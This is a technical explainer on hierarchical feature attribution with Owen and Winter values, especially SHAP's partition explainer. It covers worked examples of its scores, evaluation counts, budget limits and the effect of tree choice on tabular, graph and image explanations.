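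### One score for a category

Many models need numerical inputs, so analysts turn a category such as region into several yes/no columns, one for each possible value (one-hot encoding). A loan applicant who asks how much region mattered wants one number, but the attribution has one for each column.

When a feature such as region is split into several columns, the columns' Shapley scores may not add up to the score region would get as a single feature. Their Owen scores do add up to it if the analyst puts those columns in one group and leaves every other feature in a group of its own.

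The total is also more trustworthy than the individual column scores. Masking region columns one at a time and filling them in from another person's data can produce a person who lives in two regions or in none. The total depends only on coalitions in which all the region columns are known or all are masked, and these always describe one region. The column scores also depend on the impossible combinations, so there is little reason to report them.

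### Events and their features

Some models predict interactions in a network that changes over time, such as which student will open which page of an online course. Their input is a list of past events, each with a time, two participants and other features. Sussek and Heindorf (2026) explain such predictions at two levels in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*. One explainer gives each event a Shapley score, and the other divides an event's score among its features, its time and the participant it came from.

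If each event is treated as a group, the Owen values of these details add up to the event scores. Ordinary Shapley values for the details would not, because efficiency applies only to the full set of players. The Owen property holds for exact scores, but Sussek and Heindorf estimate the two levels with separate samples, so the sums should match only approximately in their published method.

Their sampling follows the two-stage definition. To explain one event, they draw 550 coalitions of the other events and a second sample of coalitions of the event's own details. They run the model on every combination and average over the other events to estimate the event's score for each subset of its details. Kernel SHAP then divides the event's score among the details. On a dataset of Wikipedia edits, this took about 50 seconds per event, compared with 1.8 seconds for an explanation at the event level,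 so they applied it only to the three highest-scoring events.

Sussek and Heindorf tested both explainers on four datasets by keeping only the highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring how well this preserved the model's output. Across datasets and measures, the feature-level explainer had an average rank of 1.58 among four methods and the event-level one 2.19, ahead of two earlier methods at 2.92 and 3.31. This does not show that Owen values are better than Shapley values, because the feature-level explainer can keep part of an event while the others must keep or drop it whole, and they did not test ungrouped Shapley scores for the same details.

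A more convincing result came from an artificial dataset, where the task was to predict the current time from events that were always one step apart. The model tested, TGAT, receives only the gaps between events, so it should not have been able to do this, but it was highly accurate. The event-level scores pointed to one event that carried no useful information. The Owen values assigned most of that event's score to one participant's features, which were all zero.

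Sussek and Heindorf then inspected the code. When a participant had no earlier events, the program inserted dummy events dated to time 0. The model normally gives these dummies almost no attention, but with no real events, it spread its attention evenly over them. The time elapsed since a dummy event revealed the current time.

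## How does SHAP's partition explainer compute its values?

The partition explainer in the SHAP package works with a hierarchy of features. Fulop notes that it is SHAP's default for text and images, which have far too many words or pixels to compute ordinary Shapley values. It takes a binary tree that repeatedly splits the full feature set in two, down to single features. Its scores are the tree's Winter values, which extend the Owen value to nested groups.

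### Where the tree comes from

For a table, SHAP clusters the columns by repeatedly merging the two most similar clusters. Fulop reports that it measures similarity by correlation by default. SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook, which uses income data, instead clusters features by how much information they share about the outcome. Only relationship and marital status share more than half of that information, so the notebook's summary plot shows just that cluster. The scores still depend on the whole tree of clusters, including the parts that the plot hides.

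For text, SHAP merges neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) into longer and longer passages. For images, it cuts the picture in half along its longest side, then halves each rectangle the same way until only single pixels remain, as *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes. These cuts ignore what the picture shows. ShapBPT replaces them with a tree that follows colours and shapes.

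### One split at a time

The algorithm works down the tree from the top. At each group T, it tracks a context Q, the set of features outside T that are currently known.

1. Evaluate v(∅) and v(N). The full feature set starts with an empty context and a weight of 1.
2. Take a group T in a context Q. The values v(Q) and v(Q ∪ T) are already available from earlier steps. Split T into its two children, L and R, and evaluate v(Q ∪ L) and v(Q ∪ R).
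3. Calculate how much each child changes the output when its sibling is absent and when its sibling is present. For L, these changes are v(Q ∪ L) − v(Q) and v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q ∪ R).
4. Give each change half of T's weight, and repeat from step 2 for each child in each of its two contexts. When a group is a single feature, add its weighted change to the feature's score.

Rashid and colleagues write this as a recursion, which they had not found in earlier publications. In the present notation, if T splits into T₁ and T₂ and feature i is in T₁, then

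Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁),

and if the algorithm does not split T any further, then

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ( v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) ) / |T|.

The score of feature i is Ωᵢ(∅, N). The division by |T| matters only when the algorithm stops at a group of several features, where it splits the group's contribution equally among them.

Suppose the tree for the running example splits the features into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and then splits each pair. The first split needs two new values, v({1, 2}) = 0 and v({3, 4}) = 7. Adding {1, 2} changes the output by 0 in the empty context and by 31 − 7 = 24 when {3, 4} is known. Adding {3, 4} changes it by 7 in the empty context and by 31 when {1, 2} is known. Averaging the two changes for each pair gives totals of 12 for {1, 2} and 19 for {3, 4}.

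The next round splits both pairs in both of their contexts, so each feature has four contributions with a weight of 1/4 each:

| Feature | Contribution to each coalition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to ∅, 0 to {2}, 0 to {3, 4}, 24 to {2, 3, 4} | 6 |
| 2 | 0 to ∅, 0 to {1}, 0 to {3, 4}, 24 to {1, 3, 4} | 6 |
| 3 | 0 to ∅, 0 to {4}, 24 to {1, 2}, 24 to {1, 2, 4} | 12 |
| 4 | 7 to ∅, 7 to {3}, 7 to {1, 2}, 7 to {1, 2, 3} | 7 |

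Each feature joins exactly one coalition of each size from 0 to 3. The same happens in any balanced tree, where every split is into equal halves. The sibling groups above a feature then have 1, 2, 4, … members, and including or excluding each group produces every size from 0 to n − 1 exactly once. Each size therefore has a weight of 1/n, as it does under Shapley. But Shapley averages over all coalitions of a given size, while the tree includes only one. For feature 3, the tree's only coalition of size two is {1, 2}, where the feature adds 24. Shapley averages that with {1, 4} and {2, 4}, where the feature adds nothing, to get 8. That gap of 16, weighted by 1/4, accounts for the whole difference between feature 3's score of 12 and its Shapley value of 8.

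The equal weights help explain why the two methods often give similar scores. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* notebook offers a different explanation. It notes that the algorithm adds each feature both to the empty coalition and to all the other features, and wrongly claims that these two contributions bound the feature's score. A feature could add nothing in either case and still add a lot to coalitions of medium size.

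### How many evaluations does it take?

An evaluation here means finding one v(S). If the analyst averages masked features over 100 background rows, one evaluation takes 100 model runs.

In a balanced tree, there are 2ᵏ groups at depth k, with the full feature set at depth 0. Each group appears in 2ᵏ contexts, because each of the k sibling groups on the path above it can be absent or present. Splitting a group in one context takes two evaluations, so each level costs 2 × 4ᵏ. Adding up the levels of a tree of depth d gives

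(2/3)(4ᵈ − 1)

evaluations beyond v(∅) and v(N). Since n = 2ᵈ, this equals (2/3)(n² − 1), which confirms the claim in SHAP's documentation that the running time is quadratic for a balanced tree.

Rashid and colleagues derive the same count from the recurrence a(d) = 4a(d − 1) + 2, since each split takes two evaluations and leaves four smaller problems. But their closed formula has d − 1 where it should have d, so it gives 2 evaluations instead of 10 for the example, which has depth 2. Their conclusion that the number of evaluations grows in proportion to 4ᵈ is still correct.

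| Features | Balanced tree, including v(∅) and v(N) | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 684 | about 4.3 billion |
| 1,024 | 699,052 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

Like the Owen value, the partition explainer requires fewer evaluations because it skips every coalition that contains part of one group and part of its sibling. Fulop also points out that it never evaluates the same coalition twice, so caching results would not reduce the number of evaluations within a single explanation.

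The number of evaluations saved depends on the shape of the tree, and clustering does not guarantee a balanced tree. If every split separates a single feature from the rest, the algorithm evaluates all 2ⁿ coalitions. In the running example, a tree that first removes feature 4 and then feature 3 needs all 16. The scores are again 6, 6, 12 and 7, which are not the Shapley values, although computing those exactly would take no more evaluations.

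### What happens when the budget runs out?

Even with quadratic growth, an image of 256 by 256 pixels, with one feature per pixel, would take about 2.9 billion evaluations, so SHAP limits the number. In an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default limit is 500 evaluations, including v(∅) and v(N). That is enough to complete a balanced tree of 16 features but not one of 32.

The order of the splits matters when the budget is limited. That version of the code next splits the group and context with the largest absolute weighted change in output. If the model has several outputs, such as one score per class, the code uses the largest change in any of the outputs it is explaining. An analyst who explains many classes at once may therefore use much of the budget on regions that matter for classes other than the one of interest.

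When the budget runs out, each unsplit group shares its remaining credit equally among its features. In the running example, the scores develop as follows:

| Evaluations so far | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 or 8 | 6 | 6 | 13.75 | 5.25 |
| 10 or 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7 |

After four evaluations, the group {3, 4} has its correct total of 19, but equal sharing gives feature 3 too little and feature 4 too much. The algorithm next splits {3, 4} in the context where {1, 2} is known, because that has the largest weighted change, 31/2 = 15.5. Feature 3 adds 24 in that context and feature 4 adds 7, which are halved to 12 and 3.5. The two features still share the 3.5 from the empty context equally, for totals of 13.75 and 5.25. Feature 4 now ranks last, although its final score of 7 puts it second.

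The scores sum to 31 in every row because each split divides a group's credit between its two children. Checking that the scores sum to the prediction therefore doesn't show whether the calculation has finished.

The explainer handles groups whose members have opposite effects especially poorly. Suppose one feature adds 10 to the output of every coalition and its sibling subtracts 10. Together they never change the output, so the explainer puts the pair at the end of the queue. If the budget runs out before the explainer splits the pair, both features score 0.

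Isolating small details in an image also takes many evaluations. Following a single branch down to depth d, in all its contexts, takes 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 2 evaluations. Even if the algorithm used its entire default number of evaluations on one branch, it could complete only seven levels, isolating a region that covers 1/128 of the picture. Rashid and colleagues therefore want a tree that reaches the relevant regions in as few cuts as possible.

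The paper describes the splitting order in two ways, and both differ from SHAP's code. In the main text, the algorithm splits the group with the largest total score, while the pseudocode in the appendix orders the queue by weight alone. All three versions give the same scores if they finish the tree, but may differ if they stop early. An analyst with enough computing time can raise the limit or use SHAP's exact explainer, which, according to SHAP, can also compute these tree-based scores without approximation.

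Users can also make the algorithm stop at a chosen group. The tree stores a distance for each split, and Fulop notes that setting it to a negative number stops the algorithm from going further down that branch. The group's total stays correct, but the algorithm divides it equally among the group's features, including any the model doesn't use.

### The fixed_context option

The fixed_context option reduces the number of model evaluations by using only one context per group. Setting it to 0 leaves the sibling absent, and setting it to 1 keeps the sibling present. Any binary tree over n features then takes 2n evaluations in total, so 1,024 features take 2,048 evaluations instead of about 700,000.

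But this shortcut can change the scores. In SHAP's older code, whatever the single context fails to account for stays with the parent group, whose members then share it equally. The running example gives:

| Setting | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contexts | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Sibling always absent (0) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Sibling always present (1) | 6 | 6 | 18 | 1 |

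With the sibling absent, {1, 2} adds nothing to the prediction and {3, 4} adds 7. The remaining 24 stays with the full feature set, so each of the four features gets 6, including feature 4, which has no part in that interaction.

With the sibling present, the features start with their leave-one-out scores of 24, 24, 24 and 7, which sum to 79. To correct the double counting, the code then subtracts 24 from the group {1, 2} and 24 from the full set. This correction reduces feature 4's score from 7 to 1. Both settings violate the dummy axiom, which requires feature 4 to receive 7 because it adds 7 to every coalition.

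The current documentation lists "auto" as the default for this option in the function that explains a single input. In the older code, "auto" meant both contexts. That code also had a disabled line that would have chosen the sibling-present version for text to save time. Either shortcut is exact if the features do not interact. The setting is worth checking before comparing scores from different sources.

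### Do the documentation's claims hold?

According to SHAP's documentation, the scores equal ordinary Shapley values for linear models. This holds if the analyst fills in masked features independently of the known ones and the algorithm works through the whole tree, because each feature then adds the same amount to every coalition it joins. The equality extends, as it does for the Owen value, to any model without interactions among three or more features.

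Conditional masking can break the equality, because a feature's contribution can then depend on which other features are known, as in Kwon and Zou's linear example. Early stopping also breaks it. If two features add 10 and 2 but the algorithm never splits the pair, both score 6. The claim also does not cover explanations of logistic regression's probabilities, because logistic regression is linear only on the log-odds scale.

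According to the SHAP documentation, a group of correlated features always gets the same total credit it would have had as a single unit, regardless of how the model behaves when masking breaks up the correlated features.

The guarantee holds only for groups that appear in the tree. In the example, {1, 2} is such a group and {1, 3} is not. The values of features 1 and 2 total 12, and this total depends only on coalitions that contain both features or neither. If the model returned 12 instead of 0 when only feature 1 is known, feature 1 would gain 3 and feature 2 would lose 3, so their total would still be 12. But the total for features 1 and 3 would rise from 18 to 21, because it depends on a coalition that contains feature 1 but not feature 3.

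According to the documentation, a group's total is protected only if the clustering groups the correlated features together. A binary tree can't always do this. If feature 2 is strongly correlated with both 1 and 3, the tree can pair it with only one of them, and only the total for all three is protected. Individual scores within a group aren't protected, and masking can still separate correlated features in different groups.

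The total for features "treated as a group" also depends on how the tree arranges the other features, so it need not equal the Shapley value computed with only that group merged. For example, feature 3 is a group of one at the bottom of the tree, and it gets 12 from the partition explainer compared with 8 under Shapley.

### Owen values or Winter values?

SHAP's documentation calls the partition explainer's results Owen values. Fulop argues that they are a special case of Winter values, and he makes the same correction in his proposal on SHAP's GitHub page to extend the package.

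The partition explainer repeatedly splits each group of features into two smaller groups, whereas the Owen value has only one level of groups. At every split, the members of each smaller group arrive together, and either group is equally likely to arrive first. These are the orders that define the Winter value.

For the tree with {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the partition explainer's values equal the Owen values because each group has only two features. They can differ for larger groups. With the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4}, features 1 to 3 have equal Owen values, but the partition explainer has to split them into a pair and a single feature. The single feature then scores twice as much as each member of the pair. Computing Owen values for this grouping requires a different program.

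The name "Owen values" has some basis. Rashid and colleagues note that Owen's 1977 paper already sketched the extension to nested groups, and game theorists sometimes call the Winter value a recursive Owen value. However, the standard Owen formula differs from the calculation that the partition explainer uses.

On a binary tree, SHAP would produce the same scores if it used Banzhaf weights at each split. With two players, both Shapley and Banzhaf give a weight of 1/2 to the other player being absent and 1/2 to its being present. The scores still sum to the prediction because each split divides a dividend between at most two groups. The two sets of weights differ only when a group has three or more children.

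### CoalitionExplainer

SHAP version 0.48.0 added CoalitionExplainer, a program for such hierarchies. The analyst writes the hierarchy as nested dictionaries, with any number of subgroups or features in each group. For example, one hierarchy in the house-price notebook has a group for house characteristics and another for the area, which contains subgroups for location and neighbours.

At each level, the method applies Shapley's weights to the siblings. For a group with two siblings, the weight is 1/3 when both are absent, 1/6 when only a particular one is present, and 1/3 when both are present. If a level has K siblings, including the group itself, the computation for that level grows in proportion to 2ᴷ, according to SHAP's notebook. The house-price hierarchy, with four features in one group and two pairs in the other, requires evaluating 52 of the 256 possible coalitions. A balanced binary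 tree would require 44.

According to Fulop, who wrote the program, it lists every combination of absent and present siblings along the path from the top of the hierarchy to each feature, and multiplies the weights from each level. It then evaluates each distinct coalition once and adds up the weighted contributions. Because it builds the whole list first, it cannot stop early and return approximate scores. Long paths also use a lot of memory, so Fulop considers the partition explainer more efficient for deep binary trees.

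The notebook compares running times on 99 California districts, using a boosted-tree model with eight features:

| Program | Hierarchy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ExactExplainer | none (Shapley values) | 10.06 s |
| CoalitionExplainer | one level with all eight features | 24.81 s |
| PartitionExplainer | binary, tree built during the run | 4.85 s |
| PartitionExplainer | binary, tree supplied | 2.14 s |
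| CoalitionExplainer | the same binary tree | 4.98 s |

CoalitionExplainer took more than twice as long as the specialised program for both kinds of hierarchy. These timings come from single runs on a small problem, so the ratios are only a rough guide. In the same notebook, CoalitionExplainer reproduced the exact Shapley values when all eight features were on one level, and it reproduced the partition explainer's scores when it used the binary tree.

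The notebook reports times of just under 4 seconds for two hierarchies with larger groups, but its code passes those hierarchies to PartitionExplainer by mistake. The times and accompanying plots therefore don't test CoalitionExplainer on the nested, non-binary hierarchies that SHAP added it to handle.

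## How much does the choice of groups or hierarchy matter?

Owen and Winter values depend on how the features are grouped, and neither the model nor the axioms determine the grouping. In the running example, feature 1 scores 6, 8 or 12 depending on the grouping. The analyst can base the grouping on subject knowledge, statistical dependence between features or, for images, a fixed grid or the contents of the picture.

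### Where do groups come from?

Some groups are obvious, such as the columns that encode one categorical variable. A lender might also group features by subject, with all the columns about past payments together. Each group's total attribution is easy to explain to an applicant, but features from different groups may still be strongly dependent.

Clustering estimates that dependence from the data. SHAP's default for tabular data uses correlation, which can miss relationships that are not roughly linear. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses the maximal information coefficient (MIC) instead. To calculate it, one lays a grid over the scatter plot of two features, measures how much knowing a point's column reduces uncertainty about its row, and divides by the logarithm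 of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The MIC is the highest result over all grids. It is 0 for independent features, never exceeds 1, and stays the same if a feature such as income is replaced by its logarithm.

They test this on seven artificial features. The first is uniform between −4π and 4π, and three others are its square, its sine and half its value, each with some noise. Two more are the coordinates of points on a noisy circle, and the last is independent of the rest. Clustering by MIC recovers these three groups. With the same cut-off, clustering by correlation pairs the first feature with its half and leaves the other five separate.

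Miroshnikov and colleagues built this example around curves that correlation misses, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in real tables. MIC also compares only two features at a time. Suppose two yes/no features are independent coin flips and a third records whether they differ. Every pair is independent, so clustering would separate all three, although any two determine the third.

Rashid and colleagues point out that the object outlines that the image model Segment Anything produces can overlap and do not form a hierarchy, so the recursive formula cannot use them directly as groups.

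### Do groups make scores more stable?

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and US rules require them to tell rejected applicants the reasons for the decision. Those reasons should not change much if the predictions barely change. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the US lender Discover Financial Services, show that the reasons can change substantially even then, and that grouping dependent features makes them more stable.

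Suppose features 1 and 2 are almost identical in the data. The models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ then give nearly the same prediction for every applicant. Suppose also that each feature averages 0 and that one applicant has a value of 1 for all three. Marginal masking, which fills in masked features regardless of the known ones, gives this applicant Shapley scores of 1, 1 and 1 under the first model and 2, 0 and 1 under the second. Conditional masking gives scores of about 1, 1 and 1 under both models, because knowing either of the first two features reveals the other. In every case, the scores of the first two features add up to about 2.

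The scores can also be far larger than the output. If features 1 and 2 share a component with standard deviation 1, and each has its own noise with standard deviation 0.01, the output of the model 10(x₁ − x₂) has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The marginal scores, 10x₁ and −10x₂, each have a standard deviation of about 10.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two models' conditional Shapley scores is at most the typical difference between their predictions. Marginal scores have no such limit in general when features are dependent.

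Grouping can extend the limit to marginal scores. Suppose the groups are independent of each other, although features inside a group may be dependent. If the analyst masks only whole groups, the known features carry no information about the masked ones, so marginal and conditional masking give the same v(S). A group's total Owen score depends only on coalitions of whole groups, so it is the same under both kinds of masking, and it is stable.

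Adding up ordinary Shapley scores does not give this guarantee, because they also use coalitions that split groups. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* calls such sums "trivial" group explainers, since the scores are calculated without using the groups. For example, suppose a model returns x₂ × x₃, where both features average 0, feature 1 is an exact copy of feature 2, and feature 3 is independent of them. For a prediction of 12, features 1 and 2 have a total Shapley score of 6 under marginal masking and 4 under conditional masking. If they form a group, their total Owen score is 6 under both.

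The guarantee applies to group totals and to any feature that is alone in its group, but not to the individual scores of dependent features that share a group. In the example with two near-copies, the Owen scores under marginal masking still change from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0, because each feature's contribution is the same in every coalition. The guarantee also requires the groups to be independent, which is only approximately true in real data. Larger groups are closer to independent but give a less detailed explanation of the prediction. With all features in one group, the only stable score is the prediction minus the baseline.

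Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two kinds of boosted trees on the same 25,000 artificial examples. Features 1 and 2 had nearly equal values, feature 3 was independent of them, and the outcome was 3x₂x₃ plus noise. One model relied heavily on feature 1 and the other nearly ignored it. Their predictions typically differed by 0.09, but their marginal Shapley scores differed by 0.18 for feature 1 and 0.19 for feature 2.

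When features 1 and 2 were grouped, their joint score differed by only 0.05. The paper gives a difference of 0.49 for feature 3 after grouping, but this must be a misprint, probably for 0.049. The two group scores add up to the prediction minus a baseline, so feature 3's score cannot differ by 0.49 when the predictions differ by 0.09 and the joint score differs by 0.05.

Grouping also helps when many columns carry the same information. With conditional masking, twenty near-copies of income would each get about a twentieth of the credit, and a less useful feature with no copies could rank above all of them. The total credit for the twenty copies would show how much income mattered.

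### Do trees that follow the picture work better?

For images, Rashid and colleagues compared SHAP's grid with their own method, ShapBPT, published at AAAI 2026. It starts with every pixel as a separate region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter,

where all three terms describe the merged region, and the first adds up the squared ranges of the colour channels. Small, compact regions of similar colour therefore merge first. The area term keeps the tree roughly balanced. ShapBPT then splits this tree from the top down, as the partition explainer does.

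They used four measures. Insertion and deletion track the model's output as the highest-scoring pixels appear or disappear. The other two measure the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and the area inside a hand-drawn outline of the object, calculated as the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. One averages this overlap over all possible cut-offs for "highest-scoring", and the other uses the overlap at the best cut-off.

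| Data | Images | Model explained | Content-based tree compared with the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | 574 | ResNet50 | slightly worse on insertion, better on deletion, strong on overlap |
| The same photographs | 574 | artificial linear model | better at every budget tested |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | 621 | SwinViT | better on all four measures |
| MS-COCO scenes | 274 | Yolo11s object detector | better on most measures |
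| CelebA faces | 400 | network that detects hair colour and eyeglasses | strong, especially on overlap |
| MVTec hazelnuts | 280 | defect detector | clearly better, especially on best overlap |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | 593 | ViT-Base16 | clearly better |

(The paper also gives 106 and 436 as the number of face images.)

The comparison also included LIME, which divides the picture into fixed regions before explaining it, and several gradient-based methods. The content-based trees performed best on average across the experiments, and with only 100 evaluations they beat most of the other methods. In the first experiment, only GradCAM, which uses the network's internal activations, matched their overlap with the object. Rashid and colleagues report significant differences in every experiment, but they tested only whether all 9 to 14 methods have the same average and did not test the content-based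 tree against the grid.

The second experiment shows most clearly where the advantage comes from. Its artificial model returns the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. A given pixel adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so its exact score is the same under every tree. The computed scores can differ between trees only because the calculation stops early and shares a region's credit equally among its pixels. Equal sharing causes no error if the region lies entirely inside or outside the object, and a tree that follows colours reaches such regions sooner. When Rashid and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 evaluations, the grid needed far more evaluations than the colour-based tree to achieve similar results.

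The other experiments also used at most 1,000 evaluations per image, far too few to finish the calculation for a tree over all the pixels of a photograph. They show which tree gives a better approximate map with few evaluations, but not which would give better scores if the calculation finished.

Rashid and colleagues tested the merging rule on 100 images, with 100 evaluations each. Removing the colour term reduced average overlap by 12.6% and best overlap by 24.4%, while removing the perimeter term reduced them by only 2.7% and 3.8%. The tree without colour depends only on the size and shape of regions, so most of the benefit seems to come from the picture's content, at least for overlap.

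They also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four photographs, from most to least helpful for understanding the model's prediction. The students had a technical background in machine learning but no in-depth knowledge of explanation methods.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based tree | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
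| SHAP's grid | 6% | 3.24 |

The grid came last in 38 of the 80 rankings. The content-based tree's lead over the grid was statistically significant (p = 0.00008), but its leads over GradCAM and LIME were not (p = 0.08 and 0.09). Participants said they liked the tree's clear, crisp maps, but they had no way to check whether those maps described the model correctly.

Overlap has a similar weakness. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanation highlights the water and scores badly. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that an outline only weakly approximates what a model has learned. The best-overlap measure also uses the outline to set its cut-off, and a user would not have the outline.

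Insertion and deletion test the model's response, but in the first experiment they disagreed about which tree was better. They are also imperfect tests, because greying out a region that follows an object's edge can leave a recognisable silhouette. Content-based trees are a reasonable default when the budget is small and the user wants to locate an object. There is weaker evidence that these trees better describe the model's reasoning.

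### Must a region agree with its parts?

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that a hierarchy should also be consistent with the model. If the model detects a dog in a small region that shows the dog's face, it should still detect a dog in any larger region of the tree that contains the face. They call this the positive T-property.

A fixed grid can violate it because the larger rectangle may add enough background to change the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues say the same of SLIC, a common method that groups pixels by colour and position, but they prove this only for the grid.

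The O-Shap method first divides the image along detected edges. It then runs the model on each region with the rest masked, and merges neighbouring regions that produce similar outputs. The process repeats until one region covers the whole image.

Zhou and colleagues claim to prove that this satisfies the T-property, but the proof assumes that a merged region's output is the average of its parts' outputs. The running example breaks this assumption, since features 1, 2 and 3 each produce 0 alone and 24 together. Interactions can also break the property itself. If two neighbouring regions each produce 5 alone but 0 together, O-Shap is likely to merge them because their outputs are equal, and the merged region then loses the label that both parts had. The last merges are also a problem, because they must join whatever regions remain, however different their outputs are.

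Building the tree from the model's outputs also breaks linearity, because a different model can produce a different grouping. ShapBPT avoids this because its tree depends only on the image.

Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with six other methods on ImageNet-S50, using a ResNet50 classifier. These are the results for three of them:

| Measure (higher is better) | O-Shap | SHAP | h-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
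| Average overlap with the object | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Share of the map's energy on the target | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Agreement with a box around the object | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |

O-Shap scored best on overlap, almost the same as SHAP on the second measure, and worse than both on the third. None of these measures tests the model's response. Zhou and colleagues list one that does, based on changing parts of the image, but their results table has no figures for it.

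The table also omits the most important comparison for the T-property, between O-Shap and the same calculation with a grid or SLIC. For that comparison, Zhou and colleagues show heatmaps of six pictures, and the O-Shap heatmaps look better focused. This is weak evidence that the property improves explanations.

In a test on a table of income data, the correlations between O-Shap's scores resembled the correlations between the features, while those between SHAP's scores did not. This resemblance is a doubtful sign of quality, because if a model uses only one of two correlated features, an explanation of the model should give the other a score of zero.

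The table's last column shows h-Shap, a method by Teneggi, Luster and Sulam that also uses a fixed grid. It was the fastest method tested, at about 0.5 seconds per image for ResNet50, compared with 2.5 seconds for O-Shap. Rashid and colleagues left it out of their tests because it handles only yes/no value functions. These suit questions such as whether a scan shows a tumour anywhere, but other outputs must first be converted to yes or no with a threshold, which can erase smaller contributions. With a threshold of 10 in the running example, the answer is yes exactly when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, so feature 4 would score 0 instead of 7.

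### How far can the tree move the scores?

Rashid et al. and Zhou et al. compare trees by how well the resulting maps perform. They do not report how much a region's score changes from one tree to another. Zhou et al. vary the settings of their edge detector, but they judge the results by eye. For a small model, one can calculate the change in score directly.

Four features can be arranged in 15 binary trees. In the running example, feature 1 scores 12 under five of them and 6 under the other ten, while feature 4 always scores 7. Feature 1 therefore ranks above or below feature 4 depending on the tree.

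The range grows with the number of features. Suppose ten features produce an effect only when all are present, so each has a Shapley score of 10% of the effect. A tree that splits off one feature at a time gives the first feature 50% and the last two about 0.2% each. A lender who wanted to hide a sensitive feature's role could choose a tree that puts that feature at the bottom.

Even the sign of a score can depend on the tree. Suppose a model's output rises by 24 when income, A and B are all present, and falls by 24 when income, C and D are all present. Income's Shapley score is 0. If the first split separates {income, C} from {A, B, D}, income gets half of the gain and a quarter of the loss, for a score of +6. If the first split separates {income, A} from {B, C, D}, its score is −6.

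If the calculation finishes, trees can disagree only when three or more features interact, so a large disagreement is a sign of such interactions.

Averaging a hierarchical score over random trees gives the Shapley value, rather than a more neutral hierarchical score, if every feature is equally likely to occupy every position in the tree. This is because the average then treats all features alike and keeps the other three Shapley axioms. For feature 1, the average is (5 × 12 + 10 × 6)/15 = 8, which is its Shapley value. A hierarchical score therefore differs from the Shapley value only because of the tree the analyst chose, so the analyst needs a reason for that choice.

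An analyst should choose the tree before seeing the scores and report how it was built, including the similarity measure and any cut-off. The report should also give the masking method, the number of evaluations and whether the calculation finished. If features within a group are strongly dependent, the group's total is safer to report than the individual scores.

It is also worth repeating the explanation with a second plausible tree, such as one based on MIC instead of correlation, or on colours instead of a grid. If the scores differ, allowing more model evaluations can show whether the difference comes from the trees or from stopping the calculation too early. With fifteen features or fewer, the analyst can often evaluate every coalition. Those outputs determine the scores under every possible tree, so the analyst can report the full range of scores for any feature that matters to the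 decision.
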